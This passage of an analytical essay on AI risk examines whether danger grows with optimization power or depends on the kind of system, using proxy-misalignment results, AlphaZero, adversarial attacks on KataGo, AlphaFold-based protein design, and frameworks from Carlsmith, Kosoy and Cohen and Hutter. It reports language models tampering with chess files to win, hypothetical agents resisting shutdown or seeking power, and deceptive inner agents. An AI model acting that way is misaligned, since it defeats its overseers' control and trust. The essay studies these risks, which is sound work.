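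The total in this case stops at 14.1 because there is nothing left to take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if at least one of the omitted things can fall far enough. How far it can fall depends on what the machine can affect, which more optimization doesn't change.

They found two remedies that don't require a perfect goal. One is to keep the machine from changing anything its goal leaves out. The other is for people to keep updating the goal as circumstances change, provided the machine works slowly enough for them to keep up, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't interfere with the updates. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score, although they derived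 this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

Even when a goal leaves nothing out, a small error in it can have large effects. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can either pursue a goal worth M, after which it must wait a very long time for another chance, or stay in a state that is only useful as a step towards the goal. If the reward function mistakenly gives that state a value of M/20, the agent earns the most reward by staying there forever. With a wait of 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal would earn only about M/1,000 per step, compared with M/20 for staying.

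Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the most general treatment in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They define an optimizer as anything that takes a target, a starting probability for each state of the world and a power k, and returns new probabilities. At zero power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected value of the target. Nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its maximum as power grows without limit. One example multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × target value), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

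A proxy is "catastrophic" in their sense if every such optimizer, given enough power, drives what people value down to its lowest possible level. They illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one of them at 0.7 or 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent's values are the same except that it gives the crash a 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the exponential optimizer produces these results:

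| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The same error does almost no harm at low power and nearly the worst possible harm at high power. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and an agent that agreed with people about 1,023 of them could still be catastrophic. When people regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough to make catastrophe possible. If they regard some states as perfect, the agent has to be wrong about all of those and at least one other state.

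Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, a proxy can match human values arbitrarily closely on average and still be catastrophic. They construct such a proxy by adding a spike to human values at the worst possible state, so thin that tests based on random samples would almost certainly miss it. They also show that an agent can care about everything people care about and still do badly if it makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and satisfied customers might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

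They point out that these results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do model likelihood. In their model, as Aouad and colleagues summarize it, an agent that optimizes for outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability when the space of possible outcomes, a property of the domain, is large.

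### Where the harm stops

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance where the true score will start to fall. The experiments partly support this. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak only because they had a gold model to check against, and Pan and colleagues found drops that came without warning. Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimization, for example with systems that choose at random from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the best. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since in the railway example an agent that chose at random from its top two options would still crash the trains half the time.

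So the weak quantity view holds only for systems with a flawed proxy, and only past some point. Before that point, more optimization does good, and with some flawed proxies researchers found no such point.

The strong view gets much less support. Best-of-n can only select an answer that the language model might have written anyway, so its worst possible answer was already possible with a single try, just less likely. The traffic networks could stop cars in a simulation and do nothing else. Cross and colleagues measure human value on a scale from worst to best, so their railway figures would be the same for a toy train set, where the worst state is a dented engine. Maier and colleagues get from a bad score to loss of control only by also assuming that the system is a general-purpose agent that gains by preserving itself and resisting correction. Without that assumption, a system that optimizes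 too hard for a bad proxy does its own job badly, and how much harm that does depends on the job.

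## Why has AlphaZero, which is superhuman at chess and Go, been harmless?

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It is a good test of the strong quantity view because it optimizes very strongly for a target that has nothing to do with people. It also avoids a complication of the experiments with flawed rewards, because the rules of a game define winning exactly and so AlphaZero's target is what its developers wanted.

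### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs to look ahead. It runs many short simulations before each move:

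1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves through the tree of positions it has already examined, taking the move with the highest selection score each time.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there and gives a probability for each possible next move.
3. The search adds the new position to the tree and updates the average estimate for every move that led to it.
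4. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations chose. (During training it sometimes picks another, to add variety.)

The selection score favours moves that have led to good positions, that the network considers likely, and that the search has rarely tried. The standard formula is:

selection score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that chose this move. The constant c controls how much the search explores and starts at 1.25 in DeepMind's settings.

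Suppose a position has two legal moves and the search has passed through it 100 times. The first move has a probability of 0.7, an average estimate of 0.2 and 90 visits, so it scores about 0.30. The second has a probability of 0.3, an average estimate of 0.1 and 10 visits, so it scores about 0.44. The search tries the second move next, although its average estimate is lower. If that estimate stays low, the move's score drops with each visit, and after about ten more visits the search returns to the first move.

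### How it learns

The network starts with random settings and plays almost random games. Training then adjusts it to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the game's result and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the share of simulations that chose it and p is the probability the network gave it. (The full formula also includes a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large.) The first term is small when the network predicts results well, and the second is small when its probabilities match the search's choices. Because the search examines hundreds of continuations, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. The network learns to make those choices without searching, so later searches start from better guesses.

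*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on AlphaZero, says the program used 800 simulations per move during training. The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialized chips. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after four hours.

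The 2018 paper reports these matches:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program | Won 61% of games |

In the first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, people criticized the playing conditions, and AlphaZero may have had better hardware. The longer match used different conditions, and AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from being better at choosing which positions to examine.

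### What AlphaZero can represent and do

In chess, the network's input is 119 grids, each the size of the board. Most of them show where the pieces are now and where they were on the previous seven turns. The rest record whose turn it is, how many moves the players have made, and details such as whether a player can still castle. Nothing in the input describes the clock, the computer or the person on the other side of the board.

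AlphaZero assigns a probability to each of 4,672 possible chess moves. DeepMind's programmers supplied the rules of the game, which the program uses to calculate the position after each move and to detect when the game is over. They also set the probability of every illegal move to zero.

AlphaZero's training method is more general than the systems it produces. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each. The chess network cannot take a Go board or an email as input.

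Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can foresee being switched off and has some way to prevent it. AlphaZero has neither ability. Its search tree contains only sequences of legal moves, so it cannot represent a shutdown, and none of its 4,672 possible chess moves would prevent one. The robot's goal is also to win as many games as possible over its lifetime, whereas AlphaZero estimates only the result of the current game. Being switched off before the next game would not lower any of those estimates.

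More optimization took AlphaZero from random play to a level far above any human player's, but it didn't give the system any new actions or kinds of information.

AlphaZero ran inside a research laboratory, but a similar program has also been harmless in public use. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained with a similar method, has been available since 2019. Many amateurs and professionals use it, and some people have connected it to online Go servers. The computers that run it can delete files and send messages, but KataGo's search considers only where to place a stone or whether to pass.

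### Does a chess program's goal mean anything outside chess?

In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, the philosopher and AI researcher Jan Broersen objected to Omohundro's argument. He doubted that existing AI systems had goals, because people choose what a program searches for and how, but he was willing to speak of goals for the sake of argument. His main objection was that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space in which its designers defined it. A chess program's goal ranks only chess positions, not "more computing power" or "an injured opponent", so no amount of computing power could lead the program to pursue either. He called the idea of it doing so "impossible by definition". Leaving aside unforeseen software bugs, this describes AlphaZero well.

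Broersen considered the reply that a chess program could have a wider search space, and answered that this assumes what it sets out to prove. He wrote that if someone taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent. He meant this to defend ordinary chess programs, but it also concedes a lot to Omohundro, because Broersen expects the search to find harmful actions that would help a system win if its search space includes them.

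So his argument for safety applies only to systems whose search space people can write down in full. DeepMind could do this for chess because the game has a few kinds of piece, 64 squares and complete rules. Nobody could do it for an agent that can run any command on a computer, or for a system that proposes cancer treatments. Designers can forbid particular actions, but they can't check every combination of the remaining ones. Language models with AlphaZero's goal of winning at chess have tampered with the game's files when they had access to them.

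AlphaZero therefore shows that superhuman strength in a fixed domain is not enough to make a system dangerous. The way it works also gives a reason to expect a much stronger chess program to be harmless too, which a record of good behaviour alone would not. But it is not evidence about strong search over plans in the real world. Although chess is very hard for people, designers can easily define a search for good chess moves that includes no harmful options. This may not be possible for a task such as curing a disease, because any useful plan has to involve laboratories, money and people.

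### Resources and safety on the board

Training led AlphaZero to value something like resources within the game, although it doesn't try to gain power over people. Its only reward was the final result, and nobody programmed it to treat a queen as worth more than a pawn.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, recorded the network's internal activity on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested whether a simple formula could recover familiar chess concepts from it. For many concepts, this worked better than applying such a formula directly to the board position. They then used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win at many points in its training. Early on, the best predictor was material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only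 later.

Material, mobility and king safety resemble the intermediate goals in Bostrom's argument. Material is a resource, mobility keeps options open, and a player whose king is trapped under attack has lost the game. AlphaZero also reduced its opponent's options. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler on how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king", and describe a style that maximizes the mobility of its own pieces and minimizes that of its opponent's.

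AlphaZero gives up material and king safety when doing so helps it win. It often sacrifices pieces early for a benefit that comes much later. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of concepts in AlphaZero that human experts might learn, describes positions where it improves its pieces and gains space instead of recapturing material. In one, it advances the pawns that protect its king, and in another, it leaves the king in the centre instead of moving it to safety. So training did not turn material or safety into goals that AlphaZero pursues for their own sake.

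This supports instrumental convergence less than it may seem to. McGrath and colleagues found correlations, and they caution that their method can't show which concepts cause the network's estimates. Also, Bostrom's thesis is that agents with very different goals would adopt the same means, but AlphaZero's values show only that the same means help towards one goal in many positions. In antichess, a variant that a player wins by losing all their pieces, extra material is usually a burden.

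The general pressure that worries Omohundro seems to operate in chess too. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, but it learned to favor resources, freedom of action and the safety of its king. These preferences are harmless because the resources are chess pieces. A stronger version might control more of the board, but it would have no use for anything outside it.

### Planning that nobody programmed

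Broersen's objection assumes that people define the search. People did define AlphaZero's tree search, but there is evidence that similar networks also learn to look ahead on their own.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, using only its neural network and not its tree search. The researchers chose chess puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. They changed small parts of the network's internal activity and measured how much less likely it became to choose the right move. Changes on the squares where later moves in the solution would land had unusually large effects, and blocking a single connection that carries information about future moves also had a large effect.

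This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the network, but they didn't identify the full algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that it does consider more than one line, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that other patterns the network has learned can override look-ahead when it chooses a move.

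These findings weaken the idea that a system is safe because its designers know exactly what it searches for. Training can produce planning that nobody programmed, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* notes that optimization learned this way could bring new risks. But the Leela network's plans are still only about chess. Its input is a position and its output is a move, so look-ahead inside the network gives it no more access to the world than the tree search did. The same discovery would be more worrying in a network trained on human writing and computer code, because its plans could be about people or computers.

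### How amateur-level play beat a superhuman Go program

A system that is very strong in a domain may not behave reliably there. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy's network would respond to any position. It could make only normal Go moves. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

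KataGo was already stronger than the best human players at about 4,000 simulations per move, yet the attacker won 97% of games against it at that level. Human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won mainly by leading KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

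One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

More search helped KataGo, but even with 10 million simulations per move, over 2,000 times as many as before, it lost 72% of its games to the attacker. That much search takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

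This failure resembles that of a reward model under heavy optimization. KataGo's estimate of who will win is a proxy for the actual result. The estimate is accurate for most positions that arise between strong players, but the attacker searched for positions where it was wrong. KataGo's training included few useful examples of these positions because it always played against similar versions of itself.

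KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The table gives some of their results. KataGo is generally harder to beat when it runs more simulations.

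| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More training on positions from known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for the nine-round defence come from different attackers. The one that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat, but it won only 4% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. The defences therefore made attacks harder but not impossible. Defending against one fixed attack was easy, but a slightly different ring, which a person would recognize as the same trick, could defeat the program again.

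These failures were harmless for the same reason as KataGo's successes. When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, the only consequence is that it may lose the game. The attacks made it play Go badly, and there is no sign that they made it do anything else, though nobody designed them to find such a fault.

The same unreliability would matter much more in a system that controls a car or trades on financial markets, the examples Wang and colleagues give. They acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because Go has simple rules, few legal moves and programs far stronger than any person. They expect that if developers can't make a system reliable at Go, doing so for open-ended tasks will be even harder.

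## What does AlphaFold show about systems that only predict?

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. That makes it a better test than DeepMind's AlphaZero of what happens when strong optimization gives a system knowledge of the real world. AlphaZero can't show this because positions in chess and Go exist only within a game.

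### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists know the amino-acid sequences of billions of proteins, but working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how AlphaFold 2 gets from one to the other:

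1. Standard software searches databases for similar sequences from related proteins.
2. A neural network compares them. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across related proteins, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape.
3. The network builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related and refines it many times. The entries have to fit together: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
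4. A second part of the network turns the table into a position for every atom except the hydrogens, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that laboratories have determined. The training program lined up each predicted structure with the real one in many ways, measured how far the atoms were from their true positions, and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce those distances. Training took about 11 days and 10 million examples. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and the developers trained the final version on a mixture of real structures and the early version's more confident predictions.

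AlphaFold 2 competed in the 2020 CASP14 contest, in which teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had recently determined but not yet published. The median error in its predicted backbones (the proteins' main chains) was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). AlphaFold 2 does much worse when sequence databases contain fewer than about 30 sequences related to the protein, and it is weak on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins.

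AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. This method tends to give neat structures to parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The developers greatly reduced the problem by also training the model on an older AlphaFold model's predictions, which show those parts as loose loops.

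*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, August 2026) reports that DeepMind has since dissolved the team, but the public database and prediction server are still available. Scientists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they function. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein–drug combinations least like the training data. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, nobody has independently replicated that result.

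### Optimization in training and in use

Training optimized AlphaFold for accuracy on known proteins, and it ended before anyone used the network to study a new one. The finished network turns an input into an output without comparing possible actions or ranking states of the world. If a protein's real shape causes a disease, an accurate AlphaFold still predicts that shape.

Some optimization happens when AlphaFold makes a prediction. Jumper and colleagues found that, for difficult proteins, the network "searches and rearranges" parts of the structure through many layers before reaching a final structure. AlphaFold 2 also runs five trained versions of the network and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. When Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, they generated 5,000 candidate structures for each case and kept the top-ranked one. That is about 7.5 nats of optimization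 by the formula for best-of-n sampling. But all 5,000 candidates describe the same molecules, so choosing among them does not affect the molecules.

AlphaZero searches for actions, but only for moves in a game. AlphaFold models part of the physical world, and it is harmless on its own because it doesn't choose actions. Neither system shows what happens when software both models the real world and searches for ways to change it.

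### Running the predictor backwards

Protein designers have the opposite problem from the one AlphaFold solves. They know what they want a protein to do and need a sequence that will do it. As Tatsumi-Koga and Koga point out in *Protein engineering*, a chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Hardly any of them would fold into a definite shape. A good predictor makes the search much easier, because a computer can propose a sequence, check its predicted shape, and then try to improve the sequence.

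Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, did this with trRosetta, an earlier structure predictor. They began with a random sequence, for which the network's prediction was a blur. The program then replaced one amino acid at random, ran the network again and decided whether to keep the change. It repeated this 40,000 times, using the following rule:

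chance of keeping a change = e^((new score − old score) ÷ T), or 1 if the score rises

The score is higher when the predicted shape is more sharply defined, and lower when the mix of amino acids differs from that of known proteins. T starts at 0.1 and halves every 5,000 steps. A change that lowers the score by 0.05 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, and about a 0.03% chance after 20,000 steps. The program can abandon a poor design early on, but later it accepts almost only improvements.

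Anishchenko and colleagues ran this search 2,000 times and chose 129 of the designs, partly by eye, to make in bacteria. Of these, 27 (21%) formed single molecules or small clusters and had the expected type of structure. The team worked out the exact shapes of three proteins, which closely resembled the designs, although one protein had first needed changes to its surface.

Many of the other designs clumped together. The likely reason is that trRosetta was trained on natural proteins, which often have water-repelling patches where they attach to one another, and the search put similar patches on proteins that were supposed to stay separate. This is a proxy failure like the ones in language models. The search used a sharp prediction as a proxy for a protein that folds and stays separate, but some sequences with sharp predictions produced proteins that clumped.

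BindCraft, a design program from 2025, uses AlphaFold 2 to search for a new protein that will attach to a target protein chosen by the user. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that BindCraft uses the same kind of calculation as training, but adjusts the new protein's sequence instead of AlphaFold's parameters, to raise AlphaFold's confidence that the two proteins will bind. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, another network then redesigns the parts of the new protein outside the binding site so that it dissolves better, and a version of AlphaFold that was not trained on protein complexes checks the result.

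BindCraft's developers report success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts the rates for older methods generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that even using AlphaFold 2 or a similar network just to reject bad candidates raised success nearly tenfold.

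AlphaFold 2 has the same parameters whether a biologist uses it to study a natural protein or BindCraft uses it to design a new one. BindCraft adds an outer loop whose goal is a physical result, a molecule that attaches to whatever protein the user chose. People still have to make the molecule, and a user with bad intentions could choose a protein that is harmful to bind.

The loop adds optimization, and a defender of the quantity view could say that this makes the combination more dangerous. But it matters what the extra optimization selects, because someone could spend the same computing power on thousands of extra predictions for one natural protein and get only a better description of it. Even on the kind view, a system that only predicts isn't very reassuring, because BindCraft turned a predictor into part of an optimizer without retraining it. People may not stay in charge of the loop.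 Isomorphic Labs (2026) later announced that it combines its predictive models with "powerful proprietary agents", though people still design the molecules with them.

### Is imitating people a safe target?

AlphaFold's training rewarded accurate predictions about molecules. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a system that learns to predict what a person would do in each situation and then does it. Their argument is short:

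1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it.
2. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very bad imitation of a person.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

If this is right, optimizing harder for imitation makes extinction less likely, which contradicts the claim that the target doesn't matter. The argument also applies to Wentworth's worry that most plans for curing cancer would involve seizing power. An imitator would propose whatever a human researcher would be likely to propose, even if most plans that would work are very different. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators are unlikely to cause extinction, and an imitator could still do other harm, such as swindling people if it accurately imitates a swindler.

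Cohen and Hutter paraphrase six objections and respond to them. One comes from Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that predicting well requires decisions about what to think about. Some part of the system might make those decisions in pursuit of accuracy, and then discover that controlling the world's resources would make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would only ever have affected the calculation it belongs to, and that its goal would be complete as soon as the prediction was. The simplest account of what its choices affect would include only that calculation, and nothing it had observed would favour a more complicated account that included the rest of the Earth.

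Yudkowsky also argued, in 2023, that a system able to imitate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. A system that works out which emails a person would send to get computers built has not sent any. The human planning it needs to imitate is also often a bit lazy and doesn't try to use every available resource.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a system might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule has to fit all the training data, and nobody in the data took over the world to make sure of finishing a task. In a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, a text imitator comes to treat its own output as the beginning of a tale about a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter respond that a human author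 doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that author's tale wouldn't contain a working plan.

A good predictor compares many explanations of its data. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, suggested that one of them could be that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data so that they can insert deliberate, harmful errors later. Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would give more weight to a simpler explanation without the beings. They are less certain about the last objection, that training might produce an inner agent which imitates people only until training ends. They argue that further training would gradually remove such an agent, but admit that this depends on how the network is built.

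These replies are fairly convincing for a system that only imitates. Today's language models begin by learning to predict human text, but developers then train them further to earn high scores. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover that stage, and they say that reinforcement learning agents and long-term planners pose a much greater risk because their training rewards competence rather than likeness to people. The first step of the argument also concerns individuals, but a million fast copies of one person working together might achieve things no person ever has, even if each copy were a perfect imitation.

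### From proteins to people and plans

AlphaFold supports part of Cohen and Hutter's case. DeepMind optimized a network very strongly to match recorded examples, and the network gained expert knowledge of one part of the real world without becoming an agent with goals there. This is good evidence about other networks that learn to predict in this way, especially in the natural sciences.

AlphaFold is less informative about systems that predict people. It has no information about its developers or the computer it runs on, so it can't form plans about them. A protein also folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts, so training could not have rewarded AlphaFold for influencing the outcome. But a published forecast of a bank run can help cause one. If developers scored a system on forecasts that people had already read, it might learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe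 them.

AlphaFold is weak evidence about planners, because it never ranks actions by their consequences. An AI system that ran a drug programme, choosing the experiments and ordering the materials, might use AlphaFold thousands of times a day. We could still infer very little from AlphaFold's good record about what that system would do to get its drug approved.

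## Does danger depend on how much of the world a system can model and act on?

AlphaZero plans and AlphaFold models part of the real world, but neither does both. According to the view that danger depends on the kind of optimization, the systems to worry about combine planning with a world model broad enough to include people.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the systems that concern him by three properties:

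1. Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
2. Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
3. Strategic awareness: the model it plans with is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

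He says a strategically aware system could answer two questions about as well as a person could: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use this knowledge when it plans.

Carlsmith requires all three conditions because he is worried about systems that work against people's efforts to stop them. A nuclear meltdown does terrible damage, but the contamination doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. A system that doesn't plan won't seek power as a means to an end. A system that plans but lacks strategic awareness can't work out that power would help. If a system has both but lacks advanced capability, people can probably stop it.

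These conditions are only the first of six premises in Carlsmith's argument. He thought there was about a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that all six premises would hold and lead to catastrophe by then. He later raised the second estimate to more than 10%.

| Condition | AlphaZero | AlphaFold | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | No; skill at chess brings little power | Partly; it beats people at one step of biological research | Increasingly, especially in software work |
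| Agentic planning | Yes | No | Yes, once it has a task |
| Strategic awareness | No | No | It has much of the knowledge, but may not plan with it |

Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as an agentic planner. He says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. He also says that some tasks, such as classifying proteins, don't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness. The rest of the table applies his definitions to systems he didn't score.

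The last entry is the hardest to settle. A language model trained on human writing can usually answer both of Carlsmith's questions sensibly, but that doesn't show whether it uses those answers to choose its actions. An agent that edits a game's files to win at chess is clearly planning with some knowledge of the computer it runs on, but that knowledge is much less than an accurate picture of power over people.

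AlphaZero would still lack strategic awareness if it searched more. But Carlsmith leaves some room for the view that danger depends on how much a system optimizes. He says that tasks like classifying proteins don't seem to need planning at current levels of performance, but he considers it an open question what methods would emerge under extreme optimization.

His conditions also leave out affordances, so a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agentic planner. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add access to outside systems and persistence over time to a similar list, and they reject the simple claim that more capable AI means greater danger. Their framework is conceptual and includes no new measurements, but access does seem to deserve a separate entry. A badly written script that can delete files on thousands of servers could do a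 lot of damage without any strategic awareness, though it would not try to stop an engineer from switching it off.

### Systems that know nothing about the physical world

If the scope of the world model matters, a system with no information about the physical world should be very safe. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2021 conversations with Ngo that systems without rich data about the physical world are mostly safe, because they have no information about what they would be attacking.

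Kosoy's example was a system that proves theorems. Developers could train it on random statements in the formal language of set theory, which contain nothing about people. But such statements are very hard to prove, and learning to prove them might not help with the theorems that mathematicians care about. Training on those theorems would be more useful, but the choice of theorems might reveal something about the people who chose them. Kosoy suggested that the theorems people can prove might form a natural class with nothing specifically human about it. Someone would have to identify that class before training a system on it.

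Yudkowsky replied that the designers would also have to keep the system from learning too much about its own source code and the computers it ran on. But his main objection, which he had also made to Ngo, was that a safe theorem prover wouldn't stop other people from building dangerous AI. He called such a prover strategically equivalent to "an expensive rock". Kosoy answered that she hadn't claimed the prover would be useful against AI risk.

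Yudkowsky's test was very demanding, and another participant in the discussion thought a narrow, superhuman theorem prover might still be worth building. Researchers tend to avoid ideas that depend on statements they expect to be hard to prove, and an easy way to check them would let researchers explore more widely. This benefit is indirect and hard to estimate, but it would make the prover more useful than a rock.

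Kosoy had set out a fuller classification that ranks systems by how many ways they could go wrong. Several of these ways involve what she calls "daemons", harmful processes that might arise inside a learning system. After Yudkowsky's point about source code, she added a class for systems that can't use it to learn about the world.

| Class | Kind of system | Examples | Main way it could go wrong |
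|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The design rules out even far-fetched attacks | None given | None |
| I | Trained only on artificial data, with no realistic way to infer the physical world from its own code | A sufficiently simple design | Only very unlikely attacks |
| II | Trained only on artificial data | Learning Go by self-play; proving random statements | It infers something about the world from its own code |
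| III | Few possible outputs, and the same kind of data in use as in training | Telling cats from dogs | A daemon affects the world by some route other than the outputs |
| IV | Not an agent, but with many possible outputs or unfamiliar data | Language models; imitators of people | A daemon produces harmful outputs after training |
| V | Agents | Trading systems; systems that maximize advertising revenue | The system's own goal conflicts with what people want |

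Safeguards can lower a system's class, and mistakes can raise it. A program trained on a video game would move to a higher class if the game's rules revealed enough about the real world. Kosoy describes AI alignment as the problem of building systems that have the abilities of class IV or V but are as safe as class II or lower.

Kosoy's scheme and Carlsmith's conditions give quite different results for AlphaFold. AlphaFold fails two of Carlsmith's three conditions, but it probably belongs in Kosoy's class IV because it has a huge number of possible outputs and people use it on unfamiliar proteins. AlphaZero meets Carlsmith's planning condition but belongs in class II at most. Carlsmith asks whether a system would seek power, while Kosoy also counts failures that nobody has observed. Her classes are a useful list of things to check, but they are too coarse to rank systems by danger, because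 class IV contains both AlphaFold and a language model trained on millions of pages about people.

### An oracle with no model of itself

A system could also know a great deal about the world without representing its own place in it. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle that would learn to predict missing parts of data from the internet but have nothing in its world model corresponding to "me". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that the computer hosted an AI project, but it would not conclude that it was the project.

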